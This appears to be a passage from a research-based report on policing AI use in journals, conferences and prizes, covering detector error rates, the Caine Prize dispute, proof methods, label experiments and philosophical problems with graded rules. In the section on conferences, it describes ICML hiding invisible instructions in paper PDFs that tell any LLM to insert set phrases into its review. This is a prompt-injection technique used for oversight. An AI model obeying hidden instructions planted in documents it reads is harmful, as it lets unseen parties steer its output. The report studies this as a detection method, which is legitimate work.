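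Much of the gap probably comes from researchers who believed their AI use was exempt. *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI* surveyed 158 researchers, 70% of whom had used generative AI in their work. Two thirds of these users had not disclosed it in their papers, mainly because they considered the use too minor. People who deliberately hide their AI use may not admit that in a survey either, but many journals do exempt minor uses. If the flood writer used AI to smooth an article for *Science* and, as the journal allows, didn't declare it, an audit based on the excess-word method would still tend to count her article as unreported AI use, even though she had followed the rules.

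None of the word-count methods can separate polishing from drafting, so the audits don't show how many of the authors who disclosed nothing broke a rule. Gray proposes that journals require every author to state which AI tools affected the text, even if the answer is "no tools were used". Authors could then hide their AI use only by lying, which some would be unwilling to do. The low figure at BMJ Group suggests that some AI use would still go unreported if journals only added a compulsory question, and the 95 identical statements at ICLR suggest that many authors would answer with a stock paragraph.

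## Tests of AI detectors and other ways to prove AI use

An editor can't use an estimate that most authors in a field use AI to determine whether a particular author did. AI detectors can score a text within seconds, and the best commercial ones now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. But a high score shows only that the wording resembles AI text, and the institutions that used detectors in 2026 differed widely in how much weight they gave it.

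### How detectors work

Some text detectors measure how predictable the words are. They run a language model over the text and record the probability it gives each word based on the words before it. After "the water reached the", the model might give "street" a probability of one in ten and "pulpit" one in ten thousand. *Perplexity* combines these probabilities into a score that is lower for more predictable text. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the score would be 10. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. *Burstiness* measures how much the predictability varies across a text, and it tends to vary more in human writing. Epoch AI, a research group that tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors, says GPTZero relies on both measures.

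The other two, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags and use them for further training. Image detectors are mostly classifiers too. They can pick up the faint noise that a camera sensor leaves or regular patterns from a generator, but shrinking or compressing a picture can erase both.

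Software that reads a watermark looks for a known signal, so its developers can calculate how often human work would match by chance, as with the EU code's 200-token cut-off. A detector infers a text's origin from its style. Researchers can measure its error rate only on texts whose origin they know, and the rate may differ for other kinds of writing.

### Error rates on human writing

The false positive rate is the share of human-made works that a detector wrongly flags as AI-made. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) measured it on 1,992 passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% in every genre and none of the novel excerpts. GPTZero and Originality.ai reached just over 2% on short reviews. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre. These results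 make the detectors look slightly better than they would in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best cut-off score for each detector and genre, which a contest can't do without already knowing which entries are AI-made.

Epoch AI tested AI detectors at their default settings on 495 passages by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including one in ten of the fiction passages. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 495, so a clean result doesn't prove that a detector never makes mistakes.

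In a larger test, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*) ran detectors on real applications to an American master's programme, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT. Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of those older essays "AI" in any year. Counting its "mixed" label (part human, part AI) as well raised the rate to 1.4–2.8%. Each applicant submitted several essays, so 6–12% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged. A contest that bans even partial AI use would need the "mixed" label, which is much less reliable.

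Detectors also miss AI text, especially when someone tries to disguise it. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors caught nearly everything a model wrote from a simple prompt. When the model imitated a particular author, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of its passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. The best detectors also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated.

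### Non-native writers

Early detectors often mistook second-language writing for AI output. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors misclassified more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The misclassified TOEFL essays had low perplexity, meaning their wording was predictable, probably because learners rely on common words. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated after ChatGPT was asked to make the vocabulary sound more native.

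Later tests of commercial detectors are more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that detectors were more likely to wrongly flag international applicants or those who took English tests. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a finding by Turnitin, which sells detection software, that non-native writers faced more false positives only in texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI.

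Free detectors can still be useless. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics wrote before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. The test had no native writers for comparison, so it doesn't measure bias, but it shows that results depend heavily on the choice of detector. Professional human editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%.

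### How many flagged entrants are innocent

Suppose a contest receives 1,000 entries, 50 of them AI-made, and uses a detector that catches 90% of AI work. The detector flags 45 of the AI-made entries and misses five. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags an average of 9.5 of the 950 human entries. About 17% of the flagged entries (9.5 of 54.5) are therefore human work.

| False positive rate | AI-made entries flagged | Human entries flagged | Innocent share of flagged entries |
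|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 2% |
| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 2.8% | 45 | 26.6 | 37% |

The last row uses the highest rate that Isley and colleagues found for Pangram when they counted "mixed" labels.

The share of flagged entrants who are innocent also rises when fewer entrants cheat. If five of the 1,000 entries were AI-made, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about ten human entries and four or five AI-made ones, so roughly 70% of the flagged entrants would be innocent.

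Requiring two detectors to agree should reduce false accusations, but perhaps not by much. If their errors were independent, two detectors with 1% false positive rates would both flag only one in 10,000 human entries. But an unusually plain style could cause both to flag the same human entry.

### What a score can't show

Even a perfectly accurate detector could not enforce a ban on any use of AI during production, because it tests only the finished work. The Indie Game Awards relied on the studio's admission that it had used AI in making *Expedition 33*.

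A score is also a poor measure of how much AI someone used. Pangram splits a text into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and reports the percentage it flags. NeurIPS (2026) warns that a score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word. Suppose the flood essay has 3,000 words and the chatbot rewrote one 100-word paragraph. With 300-word windows, the essay would score 10% if Pangram flagged the window containing that paragraph and 0% if it didn't. With 100-word windows, the score could be about 3%. When the conference's organisers rescored the same papers with smaller windows of about 100 words, the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

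Detector scores also don't reliably separate polishing from drafting. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took abstracts from 2013–2015 and had an LLM either rewrite them or write new ones from the full articles. The detector Pangram flagged none of the originals, 64% of the rewritten abstracts and 97% of the new ones. An editor could not tell from a flag whether the author had written a draft first.

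Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They had LLMs polish human-written peer reviews without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable, because Karr and colleagues had asked for freer rewriting and Saha and colleagues did not count "mixed" labels. In Saha and colleagues' tests, AI translation also led to false accusations, but Grammarly-style edits did not.

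Polishing human writing with AI can cause detectors to make more errors in languages other than English. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai wrongly flagged as AI-generated 88% of the human-written Arabic articles that two of the tested models had polished, compared with 8% of unpolished ones.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing. They calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations among the 75,000 reviews at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2025. That assumes every reviewer polishes with AI, so the real number would be lower, but even a few dozen would be serious. A detector might give the AI translation of the flood writer's own essay a higher score than the English version with the chatbot's paragraph, although journals may care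 more about the paragraph.

### The Caine Prize review

In October 2026 an article in *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had classed "The Blue Fighter", a short story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, as entirely AI-generated. The story had just won the £10,000 Caine Prize. Kundizeza denied using AI to write the story, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, said the magazine had contacted her on a Friday and published the article that Sunday. She wished it had also found evidence from a human investigation. Vauhini Vara, who wrote the article, pointed to Pangram's internal research, which showed its assessments were rarely wrong.

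The Caine Prize reviewed the story, found "no evidence" of generative AI use, and confirmed Kundizeza as the winner in November, about a month after the accusation became public (Brittle Paper, *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review*, 2026). Even when a detector's average error rate is low, a writer can still have to answer for a single score in front of an international audience.

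African writers and others suggested on social media that people were accusing mainly non-white authors of using AI. Bartlett (2026), in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, also reports questions about racial bias. Tests of detectors can't settle whether there is racial bias in who gets accused, because a detector with equal error rates for every group would still harm one group more if people scanned its work more often.

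According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), the Caine Prize requires the publisher of every story entered for its 2027 award to make a declaration about AI. The prize must also get the writer's consent before scanning a story with a detector. This prevents the prize from checking writers secretly, but a magazine can still scan any published story. The prize may also struggle to treat a writer's refusal to allow a scan as neutral once someone has made an accusation.

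The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which faced allegations of AI use in 2026, does not use AI detectors. Farook (2026), who heads the foundation that runs the prize, said that submitting its unpublished entries to an AI checker would raise concerns about consent and artistic ownership.

Visible mistakes can be better evidence than a detector's score, because an organiser can show them to the entrant. *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening* (Li, 2026) describes a winning photograph of three sanitation workers in the Chinese city of Hohhot. Viewers noticed distorted lettering on the uniforms and awkward hands, and the organisers investigated and found that AI had generated the picture. This method works only while generators make such mistakes. People are also worse at judging polished prose. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays,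 the officers' ratings ranked an AI essay as more AI-like than a human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What conferences accepted as proof in 2026

NeurIPS relied most heavily on a detector, Pangram. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The organisers rejected 178 of 969 submissions and asked for evidence of the authors' own work on another 123. They rejected any paper that Pangram scored at 90% or more. The threshold dropped to 80% if there was other evidence, such as another rejected paper by one of the authors, and to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or not declared it.

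The organisers had checked Pangram on 159 papers from a comparable conference in 2022, and none scored 50% or higher. That is good evidence that it rarely flags a whole human-written paper as AI. Their test of permitted editing was much weaker because, although Pangram flagged none of the edited passages, they came from only ten texts. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none out of ten.

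Saha and colleagues think their results may be consistent with the NeurIPS decisions. If 3% of polished windows were wrongly flagged at random, a paper would be very unlikely to have most of its windows flagged. But an author's style might cause the same error in window after window. Such an error would usually have stood, because the 178 rejections were not normally open to appeal.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a hidden watermark instead of a detector to catch peer reviewers who used LLMs. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers put invisible instructions in each paper's PDF, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives more than ten billion possible pairs. The probability of wrongly flagging even one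 honest review across the whole conference was one in 10,000. A person also checked every flagged review.

ICML found LLM use in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use LLMs, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. Its method mainly catches people who give the whole PDF to a chatbot and copy the answer. It detects any such use, so it suits a complete ban better than a rule that permits polishing. Contests would find the method hard to copy because most entrants don't start from a file the organisers supply.

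ICLR used detectors only to decide what people should check. When two detectors both flagged a review as fully AI-generated, ICLR told the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, who considered the result alongside the quality of the review. For submitted papers, ICLR promised to act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to works that don't exist. Its automatic reference checker made mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each paper with flagged references before ICLR could reject it. Authors could also appeal.

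A false reference is easier to judge than AI use, because anyone can look for the cited work. ACL, a conference on language processing, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers already accepted for 2026. Experts confirmed each case. The rule applied whether a person or an LLM had invented the reference, so the conference could punish false citations without proving how they were produced.

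### Raw files, drafts and signed declarations

A raw file stores a camera's sensor readings before most of the processing that produces the final picture. If a rescue boat appears in a contest entry but not in the raw file, someone added it later. Raw files therefore help enforce rules about what remains in a picture. A photographer who kept the file can supply it in minutes, but one who deleted it, or used a phone that never saved one, may have no defence. A raw file can't show that the scene was genuine, since a camera can photograph a generated picture on a screen.

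For writing, version history can show how much AI was used and at what stage. NeurIPS asked authors to identify three versions of each of the 123 doubtful submissions: one from before they used AI, one from just after the largest AI edits, and the final paper. They had to show that AI had added no substantive content and that people had checked the result. This evidence is much closer to what the rule requires than a detector score, but it takes far more work. It also suits honest AI users better than wrongly flagged authors who used no AI, because those authors have no AI edits to identify. The organisers said they might consider other well-reasoned evidence.

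Version history is not conclusive either. Retyping a chatbot's answer leaves a plausible record of writing, and a writer who drafts on paper may have almost no record to show. Contests that want drafts should therefore say so before people start writing.

Signed declarations require the least work. From its 2027 awards, the design and advertising organisation D&AD will require a senior representative to sign an "Entry Validation Card" confirming that the entrants have disclosed any AI use. That person accepts responsibility for the disclosure, which should encourage agencies to ask their staff about AI use before entering. But in Isley and colleagues' study, applicants had to confirm that they hadn't used generative AI, and a detector still flagged at least one essay from 56% of them in 2025.

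Appeals work only if the accused can respond to the evidence. A plagiarism checker can show the passage that someone supposedly copied, but a detector can't identify a source, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes. A wrongly flagged writer therefore has to prove how she worked.

| Type of proof | What it can establish | Burden on an honest entrant | Main risk to an honest entrant |
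|---|---|---|---|
| Detector score | The wording or image resembles AI output | None unless flagged | A false positive, or permitted editing that looks like AI |
| Hidden instructions | Someone gave the file to an LLM and used its answer | None | Extremely small |
| Reference check | A cited work does not exist | None if the references are clear | The checker misses a real work |
| Raw file | What the camera recorded | Keeping and sending the file | The file no longer exists |
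| Version history | How the text developed | Saving versions and explaining changes | Incomplete records |
| Signed declaration | The entrant made a particular promise | A few minutes | An ambiguous question |

Combining these methods can be fairer to honest entrants. In the contest with 1,000 entries, if the organisers asked everyone for drafts, 950 honest people would have to assemble evidence. If they asked only the entrants flagged by a detector with a 1% false positive rate, nine or ten honest people would have to. The detector would still miss five AI-made entries, and any honest entrant without drafts would need another way to show that the work was her own, such as discussing it with the judges.

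## Experiments and surveys: what people count as AI-generated and how they react to labels

A rule meant to protect readers or players works best if it matches what they would call AI-generated. Few experiments directly test what people count as AI-generated. Most measure whether participants think less of an author or a work after learning how much AI the author used.

Some surveys give respondents a definition. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) told respondents that AI content covers anything generative AI created or modified, "entirely or in part", before asking what AI content they had seen on social media. Under that definition, the flood writer's photograph is partially AI-generated because software removed a passer-by and reconstructed the wall. The answers can show how often people notice such content, but not whether they would have defined it that way themselves.

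Evidence of professionals' views comes mainly from policies and public statements. The 19 festival jurors who pledged not to vote for any game made with generative AI were self-selected, so they may not represent other jurors, let alone game developers in general.

### AI use disclosed in steps of ten per cent

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, varied the disclosed amount of AI most finely. The 261 people who completed the study, all from a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each read four texts of about 20 sentences. They rated each author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and how much they wanted further contact. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text AI had "generated or edited", from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, highlighted those sentences and asked for new ratings. A chatbot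 model had actually written every text, with light human correction.

Ratings on all five measures fell as the percentage rose. The analysis fitted straight lines to the ratings, so it could not show whether they dropped sharply at a particular percentage. The lines would still have sloped downwards if readers had accepted anything up to 40% and objected to everything above it.

Participants' written explanations suggest that some readers may care whether the disclosed AI share of a text is above or below about half. In 183 responses, participants described the AI use as appropriate or merely helpful, and 68% of these concerned texts with a disclosed share below 50%. In another 103, they complained that the author had made too little effort. Of these, 77 concerned texts with a share of 50% or more, compared with about 56 if the complaints had been spread evenly over the eleven disclosed levels.

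But even a small share of AI text could still offend a reader. One participant doubted that an apology letter was sincere after learning that AI had contributed 10% of it, while another who saw the same figure on instructions for industrial equipment did not change the rating. The reasons for lower ratings also varied with the kind of text.

| Kind of text | Doubts about credibility | AI seen as inappropriate | Too little human effort |
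|---|---|---|---|
| Description, such as disaster news | 39 | 4 | 11 |
| Analysis, such as an academic essay | 37 | 5 | 19 |
| Personal reflection | 28 | 11 | 23 |
| Persuasion, including an apology | 18 | 25 | 16 |
| Fiction and poetry | 15 | 8 | 24 |
| Letters to friends | 7 | 29 | 10 |

Each row is based on about 155 written explanations. Readers of factual texts mostly worried about whether they could trust the author's knowledge, which is close to the journals' concern with accountability. Readers of fiction complained more about effort, as a contest judge might. Journals and literary prizes therefore shouldn't share a single percentage threshold, even if everyone could measure it.

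The flood essay is closest to the disaster report in the first row. One participant, who saw an 80% figure on a descriptive text, found it hard to trust the author without knowing whether the author had verified the information. An editor's fact-check would address that worry, but under EU law the same check can remove the need for a label, so readers may never learn that AI was used or that the text was checked.

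People who rated their own understanding of AI more highly were more tolerant of its use. Two juries could therefore react differently to the same disclosure if one has more members who use AI themselves.

### Judging one's own share, and disagreement among experts

People who work with AI don't always judge their contribution by how much work they did. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) describes participants who edited images with AI and then explained which edits felt like their own. One felt that repeated corrections made an edit more their own, because they had to think about how to get the result they wanted. Another tried repeatedly to fix a road, gave up and accepted the AI's version, and considered the road mostly the AI's work.

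These participants cared about whether the result followed their intention. Their view is closer to the US Copyright Office's test of control than to the Chinese and Japanese approaches that count attempts. On this view, Jason Allen's 624 prompts would support his claim to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* only if they had brought the picture closer to one he had in mind. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) cites other research in which people assigned credit according to what kind of contribution AI made, how much it contributed, and who took the initiative.

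Even experts working from a shared definition disagree about some cases. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, turned the European Commission's deepfake criteria into written instructions for classifying social media posts. Two trained coders independently assessed 453 posts and agreed on the deepfake label for 84% of them, a respectable rate for a difficult judgment. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half. The coders agreed less often on whether a post showed something "existing" (81%) than on whether it falsely appeared authentic (89%), so the Commission's broad reading of "existing" may cause more disputes than the question of deception.

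### What readers take a label to mean

Most people seem to think "AI-generated" describes how something was made. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Epstein and colleagues on the wording of labels. Participants correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI. They took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean someone intended to mislead them.

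This creates a problem for small edits. If a photographer uses AI to remove a litter bin, "manipulated" describes her picture more accurately than "generated", but it could make her look dishonest. "Modified", which appears on one of the EU's icons, may avoid that.

Labels can also be too broad. In an experiment by Altay and Gilardi, AI labels reduced trust in news headlines, even true ones, because participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. An "AI-generated" label on the flood essay could lead readers to think a chatbot wrote all 3,000 words when it had rewritten only 100. The research programme AlgoSoc concluded that a generic "AI-generated" label often gives readers too little information.

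People draw conclusions about whether content is true even when they understand that a label describes how it was made. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish process-based labels, which explain how content was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may mislead. In their experiments with misleading AI images, both kinds reduced belief. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* compared the two in Germany with 877 participants, who judged whether the events shown in twelve Instagram-style posts had really happened. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" both made people more doubtful about the AI images.

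*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which labels on AI images lowered belief in political news posts, even when the claims were true. Some of that doubt is reasonable, since a generated picture of a flood is no evidence that a street flooded, but the claim that it did may still be true.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same problem in a survey of 1,354 people, who judged true and false claims shown with AI or human-made images. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images. But they also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding what was true.

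The effect of AI labels on false claims may not be consistent. The Debrief reported an experiment with more than 400 people in which disclosing AI use made correct scientific information less credible and misinformation more credible. The experiment used social media posts about science, so the subject or the wording might explain the difference.

Incomplete labelling can also mislead people about posts without labels. In the experiments with 11,044 people, participants who saw labels on some posts considered the unlabelled ones more authentic. That inference is risky on real platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on subjects such as war, disasters and politicians.

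Suppose 30 of 100 pictures in a feed are deepfakes and the platform correctly labels ten of them. Of the 90 unlabelled pictures, 20 are still fake. A missing label should therefore lower a viewer's suspicion only slightly, from 30% to 22%, and a viewer who treats it as proof of authenticity will be wrong about those 20.

### How the EU tested its icons

The EU's AI Office tested several icon designs on people in several member states before the final code of practice appeared. It measured how noticeable, understandable and trustworthy the icons were, and how authentic they made the content seem. People noticed all the designs easily, but versions with an explicit word, such as "modified", were significantly easier to notice and understand, Freshfields reported.

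Participants said the words made it clearer what AI had done, so two of the code's three icons include them. This partly restores the distinction between generated and altered content that the drafters had dropped from the duties.

The annex to the code doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement, though it includes a commitment to publish the findings and methods. The reported results also give little evidence of whether the icons help people judge content more accurately, since a reader could fully understand "AI modified" and still doubt a true report.

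In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), 911 people saw social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. All the labels made participants more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but their trust in the label varied with its design.

### The same work with and without an AI label

To measure a penalty for AI use, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what people are told about it. *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment on short fiction, calls this a "pure attribution" design. If participants instead compare a human story with an AI story, they may prefer the human one because it is a better story.

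*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment that predates chatbots, in which people preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written. Other readers, who saw no labels, had rated the computer-written articles as more credible. The same paper cites a more recent experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label read "AI-generated" instead of "human-created".

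It also summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust because people considered the work less legitimate. Preregistration means publishing the research plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the results that fit. Trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use, so a writer under suspicion can't expect disclosure to restore readers' trust.

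Contests are a particularly bad place to disclose AI use. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which the penalty arises when people believe that some of the content they are seeing comes from AI and some does not. Judges in a contest that permits AI are in that position. If every entrant used AI, disclosing it would no longer distinguish one entry from another.

Small uses of AI seem to lower ratings less than large ones, at least when people know how small they are. In Nakano and colleagues' study, ratings fell further as the disclosed share rose. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested how AI models rated scientific papers with statements declaring increasing levels of AI involvement. Their ratings did not differ significantly between papers that declared no AI and papers that declared AI help with writing, code or research. All the models gave significantly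 lower ratings when the statement named an AI as the author, and some did so when it described an AI research agent. Human reviewers may react differently, but a conference that uses AI reviewers should probably hide such statements from them.

A plain label gives readers no way to make these distinctions. The flood writer would do better with a note that a chatbot reworded one paragraph and that she checked it than with an icon reading "AI". Even that note might put off some readers who would have thought well of the essay without it.

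When Nakano and colleagues told participants that a chatbot-written text was 0% AI, many thought more highly of its author, and one praised the author as intelligent, capable and sincere. A "human-made" label could therefore benefit someone who attaches it dishonestly.

### When it pays to stay silent

If an entrant loses *d* by disclosing her use of AI and *e* by being caught hiding it, and the chance of being caught is *p*, staying silent serves her own interests better whenever *p* × *e* is less than *d*.

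Suppose judges score the flood essay out of ten and would deduct one point for disclosed chatbot use. If there is a 5% chance that undisclosed use is discovered, the penalty must exceed 20 points for disclosure to be the better choice. The judges can take away only ten, so the rest would have to come from outside the contest, for example through damage to her reputation or a ban from future competitions.

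Disqualifying anyone who discloses AI use, as the Nebula Awards do, makes this worse by raising *d* to the value of the whole prize. Any penalty for a false declaration must therefore be large enough to offset the low chance of being caught.

Experiments are less useful for estimating how much exposure harms an author. Nakano and colleagues told participants about the AI after they had formed an opinion of the author, much as a reader might learn about it from a newspaper. No group heard it from the author first, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm an early admission would prevent. An accusation can also harm a writer whom a review later clears, as the Caine Prize case showed.

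The calculation leaves out conscience. Many people disclose AI use even when they are unlikely to be caught, as the high disclosure rate at ICLR suggests. The calculation also assumes that entrants remember whether they used AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember which work they created with AI and which without, so some false declarations may be honest mistakes. It is therefore safer to have entrants record their AI use as they work than to ask them about it at the deadline.

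Organisers who only want to know about AI use could reduce *d* by collecting disclosures on a form that judges do not see until they have scored the entries. This would not work for a contest that wants judges to consider AI use. Such a contest could at least ask entrants how they used AI, so that judges do not treat a reworded paragraph like a generated essay.

### Stated opinions and measured choices

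People often ask for labels without anticipating their effects. The 18 people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups thought labels would help them avoid deception, though they doubted that platforms could apply them well. In the larger survey, labels helped with AI images but made people judge other posts less accurately.

Thinking less of labelled content does not always change what people do. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made policy articles seem less accurate but had few wider effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) based its finding on messages about four subjects, including the salaries of college athletes and imported medicines. A reader can trust an argument less because AI wrote it and still agree with it, which seriously limits how much regulators can use labels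 to counter AI propaganda.

Studies disagree on whether labels reduce engagement. The ten label designs in *Labeling Synthetic Content* did not significantly change whether people would like, comment on or share posts. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian experiment using an imitation of Facebook, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. But participants in the experiments with 11,044 people were less willing to share labelled posts, and Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found lower engagement with labelled content. They warn that lower engagement could discourage creators from disclosing AI use. Differences in label size and post type may explain some of the conflict, and people may also have overlooked the small labels.

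Purchases would be better evidence than answers about a simulated feed. *Slotbound* sold well on Steam even though its developer used generative AI, but we can't tell from one game how many customers stayed away. Estimating lost sales would require comparing similar games with and without an AI notice, and developers who use AI may also differ from others in budget and experience.

The samples are another reason for caution. Nakano and colleagues' participants were Japanese crowdworkers who received 600 yen to rate invented authors, and they were not buying a book or awarding a prize. Sixteen of the 18 people in the focus groups scored in the highest of three bands for favourable attitudes to AI, and all had signed up to an online research site. Such people may be more comfortable with technology than the general public. Contest judges differ from both groups because they have to defend their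 choices to the entrants who lost.

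## Theory: can a flat ban or a graded rule hold on a continuum of assistance?

Nakano and colleagues changed the disclosed share of AI in steps of ten per cent, but the steps could be as small as one word. Suppose the flood writer has drafted all 3,000 words of her essay and an AI tool suggests a replacement for one of them. Accepting it surely doesn't turn a human essay into an AI essay, and neither does accepting a second or a third. But if no single replacement does, the essay is still human after the tool has replaced all 3,000 words.

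This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to make a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. The argument relies on *tolerance*, the assumption that if a word applies to one case, it also applies to any case that differs only slightly.

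### Why the clear cases stay clear

The argument also works backwards. If the writer starts with a chatbot's essay and replaces one word at a time with her own, no single replacement seems to make it human-written, so by this reasoning the essay is still AI-generated when she has written all of it. The same reasoning supports opposite conclusions about AI help, which is a good reason to distrust it.

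Philosophers disagree about where the sorites argument goes wrong. Epistemicists think that there is an exact boundary, perhaps at the 1,412th suggestion, but that nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists think that the meaning of a vague word leaves several acceptable places to draw the line. Some suggestion is the first to cross each acceptable line, but no single suggestion is the first to cross all of them. Both accounts reject tolerance, the principle that one more suggestion never makes the difference. On either account, an essay with one corrected spelling is still human-written and an essay produced from a single short prompt is not, so a contest can decide both cases without settling the borderline ones.

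The argument also works only if cases lie along a single scale, but AI help varies in kind as well as amount. Correcting 300 commas changes more of the essay than adding one invented quotation from a survivor, but the quotation matters far more. A rule-maker can draw the line at a change in kind, such as when the tool adds a factual claim. Some cases will still be borderline, but the rule no longer depends on counting words.

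Some people wrongly use the same reasoning to make a slippery slope argument that a journal that allows a spelling checker will have no principled way to refuse a paper written entirely by a chatbot. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that any workable answer to the paradox blocks the slide somewhere. A respectable slippery slope argument needs evidence that allowing one thing will probably lead people to allow the next. *Science* did relax its ban on AI text within a few years, but it still requires authors to declare AI drafting.

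A line can be legitimate even if nothing special happens at the point where it is drawn. Turning sixteen doesn't make someone a safe driver, but a state that wants to keep young children from driving has to choose some age.

Vague rules also lead to arbitrary decisions. Asgeirsson discusses an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". One day's delay should make no difference, but if a court faces a long line of defendants who differ only in that each has waited a day longer than the last, at some point it will try one and release the next. Endicott adds that a precise limit can also be arbitrary if it departs from the reasons for the law. A 10% cap on AI text would be precise, but it could exclude a well-checked translation and allow the invented quotation.

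### Rules that catch too much and too little

Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that precise limits are a problem because a rule turns its purpose into a generalisation, and the two never match exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, admits a bear.

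A ban on AI at any stage is poorly suited to keeping competition fair, because it excludes a novelist who gained almost nothing by asking a chatbot for the name of a fish but admits one whose wealthy family paid for two years of private editing.

In Schauer's account, such mismatches do not make a rule defective. A rule exists only if people follow it even when the result does not serve the rule's purpose. The Indie Game Awards treated their ban this way when they disqualified *Expedition 33* over temporary artwork. If the organisers had asked whether the artwork gave the studio an unfair advantage, the ban would have been only a rule of thumb. Schauer also describes a middle course, in which the decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule among the reasons. A committee could then excuse a trivial breach only if the injustice of enforcing the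 ban outweighed the harm that excusing the breach would do to everyone who had relied on the ban.

A precise rule also gives less power to the person enforcing it. A police officer enforcing a limit of 55 miles per hour decides only how fast a car was going, but an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what is safe. An entrant who distrusts the jury may prefer a harsh ban to a rule against "substantial" AI use. The ban still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to decide whether a phone's noise reduction counts as generative AI.

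### When a rule costs less than a standard

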